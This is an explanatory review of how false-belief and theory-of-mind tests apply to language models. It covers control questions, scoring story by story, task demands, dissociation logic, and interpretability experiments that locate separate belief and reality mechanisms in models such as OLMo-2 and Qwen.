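In every test of every model, the answer changed to the believed colour and never to the colour from the other text. A pattern from a text about reality changed an answer about Anna's belief to the real colour. The two patterns are largely separate, since either one had at most 28% of the normal effect when the researchers used it in place of the other.

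Copying a pattern can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that pattern. Steele and colleagues therefore removed the router while OLMo-2 was answering normally, and its accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero. When they removed the matching pattern for reality questions, accuracy on those fell from 100% to 2%. Removing a random pattern of the same size made almost no difference.

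These effects are much larger than those of removing units located with photograph stories, and they suggest how a model could show a reality bias without lacking any information. The believed colour could be in the slot, but the router might select the real one.

In the main test, however, the text states Anna's belief, so the model doesn't have to infer it from what she saw. A different experiment requires that inference. Anna sees Ben paint the cup blue but doesn't see somebody repaint it red. A pattern that Steele and colleagues located using stated beliefs also controlled most of the answers about inferred ones, which suggests that the model stores both kinds of belief in the same slot. They did not locate the part of the model that infers Anna's belief from what she saw, the step that gave many models trouble on ToMi.

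### Paintings, possibilities and the past

A router that separates belief from reality might also separate reality from other contexts, such as a painting, yesterday, or "if things were different". In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, the same researchers (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested whether a model uses one mechanism for all such contexts. Their texts are very simple, such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green."

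The researchers found a pattern that controlled the answer in one context and then used it unchanged in others. The test covered five kinds of context: beliefs, paintings, hypothetical situations, possibilities ("possibly, the cup is green") and the past. Other parts of the study used dreams, films and reported speech, but this test did not.

The result is a transfer index, which compares the pattern's effect in a new context with its effect in its own:

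index = (effect in the new context − effect of a random pattern) / (effect in its own context − effect of a random pattern)

Suppose a pattern changes the answer in 100% of cases in its own context and 83% in a new one, and a random pattern of the same size changes it in 35%. The index is then (83 − 35) / (100 − 35), or about 0.74.

| Model | Average index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
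| Pythia-2.8b | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

Steele and colleagues decided in advance that an index of at least 0.7 would count as one shared mechanism. All three averages meet this threshold, but the lowest of the three runs is below it for both Qwen and Falcon.

Paintings rather than beliefs stood out, because patterns located with paintings worked less well in other contexts in all three models. Patterns transferred slightly better between beliefs and hypothetical or possible situations than between other contexts of different kinds. The link between beliefs and pictures, which matters most for a comparison with photograph stories, is therefore one of the weaker ones.

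These paintings also differ from the photograph in Zaitchik's 1990 false-photograph task. The text states what the painting shows, and nothing suggests that the real cup was ever green. The model doesn't have to work out that a picture still shows how a scene looked before it changed.

In another experiment, Steele and colleagues gave a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, texts in which it had to infer what a picture showed from information about its subject. They had already located a pattern using beliefs inferred from what somebody saw, and this pattern controlled the answers about pictures almost completely, with a transfer of 0.996. This is the most direct sign in these studies that a language model handles inferred beliefs and inferred pictures in the same way, but it comes from a single model.

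### Whether models handle belief separately

The transfer test can't fully answer this question because each text contains only two colours, the real one and one other. A model with a single switch between "real" and "not real" would show perfect transfer, but it could not distinguish Anna's belief from a painting if a text contained both. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether two such contexts have separate routers.

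There is evidence that some models use more than one router. When a text describes a painting within someone's belief, the router for the painting is almost entirely separate from the one for the belief. The routers for what Alice used to believe and what she believes now are also almost entirely separate. Both experiments used larger models, with at least 7 billion parameters.

Another of their experiments shows that changing what a model reports can leave what it does with the information unchanged. They told Qwen2.5-3B that blue and green objects go to Anna and that red and brown ones go to Ben. One pattern always changed the colour the model reported but never changed who got the object. Another always changed who got the object and changed the reported colour about a third of the time. The test involved no beliefs, but a similar split might explain why some models tested on BigToM named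 one state as a character's belief but chose an action that suited the other.

The narrow range of texts limits all these results. The belief experiments use a few sentence patterns and a small set of colours, and the tests of other contexts use only four colours. Steele and colleagues found that the router still worked when they replaced "believes" with "reckons" or "is convinced", so it doesn't depend on that one word. But a model could need mechanisms for a story with several people, objects and rooms that it doesn't need for a sentence about a cup.

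Model size is a more serious problem for the claim that belief has no special status. The transfer index of 0.71–0.89 comes from three models with about 3 billion parameters each. When Steele and colleagues gave these models the test in which an observer sees only one of two painters, none answered reliably. Qwen's accuracy depended heavily on the order of events, Pythia mostly named the last colour, and Falcon's answers were erratic. The researchers therefore used models with at least 7 billion parameters for their main experiments on belief. Pythia has the highest transfer index of the three, yet it shows no sign of working out what the observer believes. The absence of separate machinery for beliefs is unsurprising in a model that can't do this, and it is weak evidence about larger models that can.

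## What each pattern of passes and failures supports

A model that knows where the marble is and where it was, but gives the wrong answer about Sally, seems to have a specific problem with other people's beliefs. Baron-Cohen and colleagues drew that conclusion about most of the autistic children they tested in 1985, and GPT-3's high factual scores and low belief scores on ToMi invite the same conclusion about a language model. In numbered steps, the argument is:

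1. To answer a false-belief question correctly, a model has to understand the story, retain the object's locations and track the character's perspective, which means working out what the character saw and therefore believes.
2. To answer the reality and memory questions correctly, it only has to understand the story and retain the locations.
3. The model answers the reality and memory questions correctly.
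4. The model answers the false-belief question wrongly.
5. Therefore, its perspective tracking is at fault.

This is an argument by elimination, so it depends on the list in premise 1 being complete. If the belief question also requires something that isn't on the list, that may be what caused the failure.

### Testing the premises

*Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) gives a reason to think the list in premise 1 is incomplete. Beliefs are normally true, so a child can usually use a simple rule to predict what people will do, such as that they will act to get what they want. The child has to override that rule to answer the question about Sally. The same is true of every false-belief question, however simple its wording, but not of either control question.

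A model may be able to answer the control questions correctly without understanding the story, for example by naming the last container mentioned whenever the question includes the word "really". In the Sally-Anne test, the control questions also don't check whether the model noticed Sally's absence. That would take a further question, such as "Was Sally in the room when Anne moved the marble?"

Premises 3 and 4 are observations, but both have to be true of the same story, which average scores can't show. Whether these premises hold may also depend on the scoring method. GPT-3's result on the passages by Trott and colleagues changed little between two methods. It was right 74.5% of the time when they compared the probabilities of the two locations and 73.4% when they took its most probable next word.

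### Four objections to the conclusion

A belief question takes more steps than a control question, so a model that is slightly unreliable at every step will do worse on it. Suppose a control question takes one step, a belief question takes four, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will score 90% on the control questions and 0.9^4, or about 66%, on the belief questions, even though no step is harder than the others.

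This explanation works less well when the control scores are nearly perfect. In the ToMi test by Wilf and colleagues, GPT-4 answered all 200 control questions correctly. If it had a 3% chance of error on each, it would have had only a 0.2% chance of a perfect score. Even with that error rate, it would answer a four-step belief question correctly about 89% of the time, but it scored 25.5% on false-belief questions. At least one step in the belief questions must therefore have been much harder for it than answering a control question.

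A better control would take about as many steps as the belief question but involve no belief. One candidate is "Where was the marble when Sally left the room?" The model has to connect Sally's movements with the marble's location at that moment, and the right answer is the same as for the belief question in both the one-move and two-move stories. If a model gets this question right and the belief question wrong, the number of steps probably doesn't explain the failure.

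The marble's true location is the right answer to the reality question but a tempting wrong answer to the belief question. Bloom and German describe a "screens task" that involves the same temptation but doesn't ask about a belief. A child sees a marble go into a box, which is then hidden by a screen. In front of the screen, the experimenter puts another marble in a replica box, then moves that marble to a replica basket. Three-year-olds fail when asked where the marble behind the screen is. Young children also do poorly on questions about where an object would be if some earlier event had not happened.

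Three-year-olds fail the screens, photograph and belief tasks, so Bloom and German argue that their failure on the belief task isn't evidence of a specific problem with beliefs. Older autistic children fail only the belief task, which makes a specific problem more plausible for them, though the results with false signs leave some doubt.

Some evidence also suggests that the competing answer doesn't fully explain children's errors. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Control*, Perner, Lang and Kloo gave 56 children aged three to six a card-sorting test of mental control and two kinds of belief question. For one kind, the children had to predict what a character would do, and for the other, they had to explain what the character did. The explanation question isn't supposed to require the child to hold back the true location, yet both kinds correlated equally strongly with card sorting (0.65).

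A researcher testing a language model can weaken the competing answer by having Anne take the marble away and leaving its new location out of the story. The researcher can also measure how strongly the true location affects the answer. Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff (2013) designed a task for children and adults that measures how far knowing an object's actual location biases where they expect a mistaken character to search. For a model, the researcher could compare the probabilities of "basket" and "box" on the memory and belief questions. If "basket" is 20 times as likely as "box" on the memory question but only twice as likely on the belief question, the model passes both, but the true location may still be influencing its answer about Sally.

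Control questions contain phrases such as "in the beginning", while belief questions contain a name and often the word "thinks". Trott and colleagues found that GPT-3 leaned towards the object's true location after "goes to get" and towards its first location after "thinks". A model can therefore seem to have a reality bias with one wording but not another.

Wording can't explain a difference between true-belief and false-belief stories that end with the same question. Tests can control for wording by using both conditions, asking the belief question in at least two ways, and giving the factual questions the same form as the belief question, such as "The marble is in the" and "Sally thinks the marble is in the".

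**Controls at ceiling.** If a model gets every control question right, its score can't show whether it followed the story easily or only just well enough. That is fine if the controls are only meant to show that the model knew the facts, but it is a problem if the researcher wants to compare how hard the questions are, because a model's weakness might show up only on the harder one.

To compare the difficulty of control and belief questions, researchers can lengthen the stories until control scores fall well below 100%, then check whether belief scores fall in parallel. Differences between scores near 100% are also easier to judge in log-odds than in percentage points. A drop from 98% to 93% is 1.3 in log-odds, while a drop from 60% to 50% is only 0.4.

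### The other patterns

Each combination of passes and failures has more than one possible explanation.

| Result | Explanations it leaves standing | What would help to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Controls passed, belief failed | Poor perspective tracking, reality bias, too many steps, wording, overlooking Sally's absence | Ask where the marble was when Sally left, and whether she saw the move |
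| Controls and belief failed | Weak state tracking, answers in the wrong form, a separate problem with beliefs as well | Shorten the story or offer answer options |
| Only memory failed | Weak tracking of early events, trouble with the words "in the beginning", a shortcut on the belief question | Use a two-move story |
| Belief passed, controls failed | Missing the last move, always naming the first location, trouble with the form of the control question, genuine perspective tracking | Use a two-move story and reword the controls |
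| Belief and photograph failed | A general difficulty with outdated representations, reality bias, weak inference, two unrelated difficulties | Examine the wrong answers, and add sign stories and other inference questions |

When a model fails both the controls and the belief question, the result doesn't show whether it can reason about beliefs. It may have missed the belief question because it didn't know the facts, or it may have two separate problems. One way to check is to make the story easier to follow and see whether the belief score recovers, as it did when researchers cut the storage of the memory network tested on ToM-bAbI.

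If a model fails only the memory question, the interpretation depends on the story. In the one-move story, a model that answers "basket" only when asked about Sally could be using a shortcut for questions about people, or it could be misreading "in the beginning". In a longer story, Sally's belief may depend on a later location, so it makes more sense to check whether the model can identify where the object was when Sally last saw it than to exclude the story.

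A model that passes the belief question but fails the reality question may have missed Anne's move, or it may name the first location whatever the question. The true-belief condition doesn't separate these explanations well, because a model that misses the move there will also say "basket". In the two-move story, a model that always names the first location answers "basket" to every question, while one that misses only the last move answers "box" to both the belief and reality questions.

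A model that really tracks perspectives could produce the same result if it only had trouble with the form of the reality question, as some Flan-T5 models did. Researchers have good reason not to count these stories as successes, but they shouldn't treat them as evidence that the model can't track beliefs.

A model that fails on both beliefs and photographs may well have a general difficulty with outdated representations. Reality bias is a narrower explanation because it predicts that the model will wrongly answer with the current state. Wrong answers spread over several places, or frequent replies that the story doesn't give enough information, would count against reality bias. Equal scores on the two questions don't establish a common cause, since children's results on them were hardly correlated in the experiment by Perner, Leekam and colleagues.

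### Why average scores are not enough

Suppose a model gets all the control questions right in 85 of 100 stories and the belief question right in 60. The usual exclusion rule counts belief answers only from those 85 stories. The two averages aren't enough to calculate belief accuracy under this rule, because some of the 60 correct belief answers may come from the other 15 stories.

| Overlap between the two | Belief right, controls right | Belief right, controls wrong | Belief accuracy in the 85 stories |
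|---|---|---|---|
| As small as possible | 45 | 15 | 53% |
| Unrelated | 51 | 9 | 60% |
| As large as possible | 60 | 0 | 71% |

The smallest overlap is 45 because the model failed a control in only 15 stories, so at most 15 of its 60 correct belief answers can come from those. In general, if c is the proportion of stories with all controls right and b is the proportion with the belief answer right, belief accuracy among the control-passing stories lies between these limits:

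max(0, b + c − 1) / c and min(b, c) / c

With two possible locations, 53% is barely better than guessing and 71% is clearly better. The same two averages could therefore support opposite conclusions about the model.

In Trott and colleagues' study, GPT-3 got both control questions right for 86% of the passages and the belief question right for 74.5%. Its belief accuracy on the passages where it got both control questions right could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 87%. People who passed the same two checks scored 82.7% on the belief question, so the averages don't show whether GPT-3 did better or worse than people once a comparable filter is applied to its answers.

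Separate averages for each control don't show how often a model answered both correctly for the same story. If a model gets 90% of the reality questions and 95% of the memory questions right, it could have both right in anywhere from 85% to 90% of the stories.

### Scoring story by story

To avoid this problem, the researcher asks every question about every story and keeps the answers for each story together. Each question should go to the model separately, so that its answer to one can't influence the next. With one reality, one memory and one belief question, there are eight possible combinations of right and wrong answers, and the researcher can publish how many stories fall into each. Readers can calculate any average from these counts but can't recover the counts from the averages.

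Joint accuracy is only one of the eight counts, so it doesn't show why the other stories failed.

The full table also makes the exclusion rule easy to apply, but the stories that remain may not represent the original set. Suppose a test has 50 short stories and 50 long ones, and two models each answer the belief question correctly in 45 of the short stories and 25 of the long ones, for a score of 70%. Model A passes the controls in all the short stories but only 20 of the long ones, and model B passes them in all 100. If model A is right about belief in half of its remaining long stories, its score after exclusions is 55 out of 70, or 79%. Model B's score stays at 70%, so model A looks better at understanding beliefs because it was worse at following long stories.

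Exclusions can also lower a score by removing belief answers that were right only because the model missed Anne's move. The rule still keeps some stories the model failed to follow, because a model that guesses between two places on both control questions will pass both a quarter of the time.

One remedy is to compare two models only on the stories where both pass the controls, and to report results for short and long stories separately. Reporting the scores before exclusions also helps.

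In Trott and colleagues' study, human belief accuracy was 73.1% among everyone who named one of the two locations, including those who failed a check, and 82.7% after exclusions. GPT-3 scored 74.5%, so whether people appear to have done better than the model depends on the exclusion rule.

Their figures also give some idea of who the rule excluded. Roughly 270 of the excluded people named one of the two locations, and about half of them were right, as expected from guessing. Three-quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location. Most of these people were probably not paying attention, so there was a good case for removing them. GPT-3's wrong control answers may have a different cause.

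### What the false-belief task measures

Even with careful scoring, people disagree about what a wrong answer to the belief question means. Westra (2016) writes in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* that psychologists are divided over whether young children lack the concept of belief or have it but can't meet the test's demands on attention and self-control.

Bloom and German argue against treating the false-belief task as a test of theory of mind in general, because passing it takes other abilities and because a child can reason about minds without being able to pass it. They describe an experiment in which two-year-olds needed a parent's help to get a toy from a high shelf. The children named the toy and gestured towards it more often if the parent hadn't seen where it went. The children apparently took into account what the parent knew, at an age when children fail the standard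 false-belief task.

Bloom and German also point out that three-year-olds and many older autistic children fail the same task but differ greatly in how they communicate, pretend and deal with other people. The same score can therefore come from very different abilities.

They still think the task is useful, because success is informative even if failure often isn't. They write that it would be big news if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed. That reasoning doesn't carry over easily to language models. Unlike a chimpanzee, a language model may well have read thousands of stories in which someone looks in the wrong place, so its successes need controls as well as its failures.

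#### Task demands and smaller models

Psychologists call a difficulty in a test that isn't part of the ability being measured a task demand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether task demands lower the scores of weaker models more than those of stronger ones. They gave 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, four kinds of problem, each in a more and a less demanding format.

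| Problem | More demanding format | Less demanding format |
|---|---|---|
| Number patterns | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of given answers |
| Reasoning questions with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of given answers |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Measure the word's probability directly |
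| Recognising the grammatical sentence | Answer a question about which sentence is better | Compare the sentences' probabilities |

The models generally did better in the less demanding format, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. This effect of size was statistically significant for every kind of problem except the reasoning questions, and it was largely absent in the Pythia family. On number patterns and word prediction, Hu and Frank also found that the gap was larger earlier in OLMo 7B's training.

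None of these problems involves theory of mind, and the demands came from the answer format, not from extra characters or events, so the study doesn't show how much a complicated story lowers a belief score. But it gives a reason to treat a gap between control and belief scores as weaker evidence in a small model than in a large one, particularly if the belief question also has a harder answer format.

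#### Matching behaviour or matching computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think that researchers disagree about whether language models have theory of mind partly because some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Hu and colleagues observe that most of the evidence for theory of mind in these models concerns answers and most of the evidence against it concerns computation, so both sides could be right.

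The mirror test illustrates the difference. An animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection, and touching the forehead counts as recognising oneself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but that wouldn't show that the test is useless for children.

Hu and colleagues favour studying the computation behind a model's answers, and list several ways a model could be right for the wrong reasons. In a story where a fork moves from the kitchen to the bedroom, a model may say that the owner will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually kept there. A company may also train its model on published examples that the model got wrong. The model then passes them, but its method may be no more general than before. They therefore recommend testing openly available models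 that don't change between studies.

A model can also answer incorrectly for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. Researchers make stories harder to expose shortcuts, but harder stories also test other abilities. One story by Shapira and colleagues describes a hard drive's label as "confusingly" wrong. A reader may take this word as a hint that somebody will be confused, even though the character's boss then tells her to ignore the label. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what else a test demands, include controls for those demands, and measure human performance instead of assuming it is perfect.

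Researchers can use control questions to compare a model's behaviour with people's, since two respondents with the same belief score may make very different mistakes about facts and beliefs. They can also study the model's computation by using each control to rule out particular methods of reaching the answer, though no set of questions can rule out every alternative method.

Trott and colleagues describe three positions on what to conclude when a model passes.

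| Position | What follows if a model passes |
|---|---|
| Behaviour is the criterion for ability | The model can attribute beliefs, at least to some degree |
| Language models can't attribute beliefs because of what they are | The test is flawed, even for people |
| A test can be valid for one kind of respondent and not another | The test may still be valid for people, but the model may have passed in a different way |

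Trott and colleagues don't choose between these positions. Evidence can't change the mind of someone who holds the second, but it can count for or against the third, because researchers can investigate how people and models reach their answers. They recommend using many different tests, since a shortcut that works in one kind of story is less likely to work in all of them.

### Single and double dissociations

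A model that passes the controls and fails the belief question shows a single dissociation. If the researcher scores story by story, this is good evidence that the model didn't fail because it lacked the facts the controls cover. A single dissociation is not good evidence that the model has separate mechanisms for facts and beliefs.

Davies explains why in *Double Dissociation*, using the example of patients with brain damage. If two tasks depend on the same mental system but one needs more of it, moderate damage can impair the harder task and leave the easier one intact. Psychologists call the resulting difference a resource artefact. Similarly, a small weakness in a model's general ability to follow a story could cause errors about beliefs before it causes any about reality.

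Even a double dissociation, in which two patients have opposite strengths, can result from a difference in a single shared resource if one patient is worse than the other on both tasks. For example, one model might score 95% on reality questions and 80% on belief questions, while another scores 30% and 50%. Their strengths are reversed, but a single difference in ability could explain the scores if the belief questions have two answer options and the reality questions are open-ended, because guessing would keep the weaker model's belief score near 50%.

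Ruling out this explanation requires each model to beat the other on one of the tasks. Flan-T5-XL and LLaMA-7B met this condition on the corrected ToMi stories, where Flan-T5-XL scored far higher on reality (97% against 37%) and far lower on first-order false belief (18% against 66%). No single ability that improves both scores can explain this result, but the two models need not have separate mechanisms for reality and belief either. Their true-belief scores suggest that, when asked about a person, Flan-T5-XL may have tended to name the current location and LLaMA-7B the first one. These opposite habits would produce the double dissociation without either model working out what anyone believes.

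Kadlec and van Rooij discuss a stronger pattern, the reversed association, which Dunn and Kirsner described in 1988. In this pattern, two scores rise together in some comparisons and move in opposite directions in others. On the same ToMi stories, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 Curie on both reality and false-belief questions, while Flan-T5-XL did better than Curie on reality questions but worse on false-belief questions. According to Kadlec and van Rooij, a reversed association is enough to infer that at least two processes affect the scores. It isn't enough to identify those processes, which here could be general reading ability and a habit of naming a particular location.

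Davies concludes that a double dissociation never proves that two tasks have separate mechanisms. It supports separate mechanisms to the extent that they explain the results better than the alternatives do. The tasks may instead share some parts of a system and not others, or use all the same parts to different degrees.

#### Damaged neural networks

Experiments on artificial neural networks make the alternatives easier to see, because researchers know how the networks are built. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria trained simple networks on items that followed a common rule and on exceptions, then removed connections or units. Small networks could show apparent double dissociations because losing a single unit could drastically change an answer. Larger networks mostly showed single dissociations, with the exceptions failing first.

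When the exceptions appeared in training 20 times as often as the regular items, the network learned them faster, and they survived some kinds of damage better. Bullinaria found that confounding regularity with frequency could even produce a strong double dissociation in a network without separate parts for the two kinds of item. Questions about facts and beliefs could likewise differ in how often similar questions appeared in a language model's training. A researcher who removes units and finds that belief answers fail first would have to consider this difference before concluding that those units are for beliefs.

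Other researchers found double dissociations in different kinds of system. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, damaged a network that read words aloud. Bullinaria explains that cutting connections in one place mainly affected abstract words, while cutting them in another mainly affected concrete words. Both places helped with both kinds of word, but to different degrees. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that the apparent double dissociations in their network were the extremes of ordinary variation. A researcher who damages a model many times and reports only the most striking results could mistake such extremes for a real dissociation. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports that damaging the parts of a simple electrical system one by one may not reveal how the system is divided, even when it has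 separate parts.

Researchers can remove or copy a chosen part of a language model's activity and repeat the test on the same model. When Steele and colleagues removed one pattern of activity from OLMo-2, it failed belief questions, and when they removed another, it failed reality questions. This is good evidence that the model selects the two kinds of answer through partly separate mechanisms, at least in short texts that state the belief outright. But both mechanisms use the same stored colours, so these results don't show that the model stores beliefs and facts in separate places.
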